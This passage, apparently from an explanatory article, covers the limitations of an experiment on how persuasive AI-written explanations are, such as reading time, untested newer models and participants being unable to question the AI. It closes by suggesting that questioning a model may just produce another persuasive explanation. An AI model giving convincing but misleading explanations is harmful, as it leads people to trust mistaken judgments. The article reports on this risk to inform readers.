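Effects that depend mostly on the reader should change less. People will still need time to read 200 words, and better prose won't enable someone to judge a mole if they couldn't before. The researchers also had newer models write explanations from the persuasion experiment's prompts, and the text was similar enough that they didn't expect substantially different results, but they didn't test the new explanations on people. Participants in the experiment also couldn't reply to the AI. People who can ask a language model why it discounted a detail might catch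 more mistakes, or they might just get another persuasive explanation.
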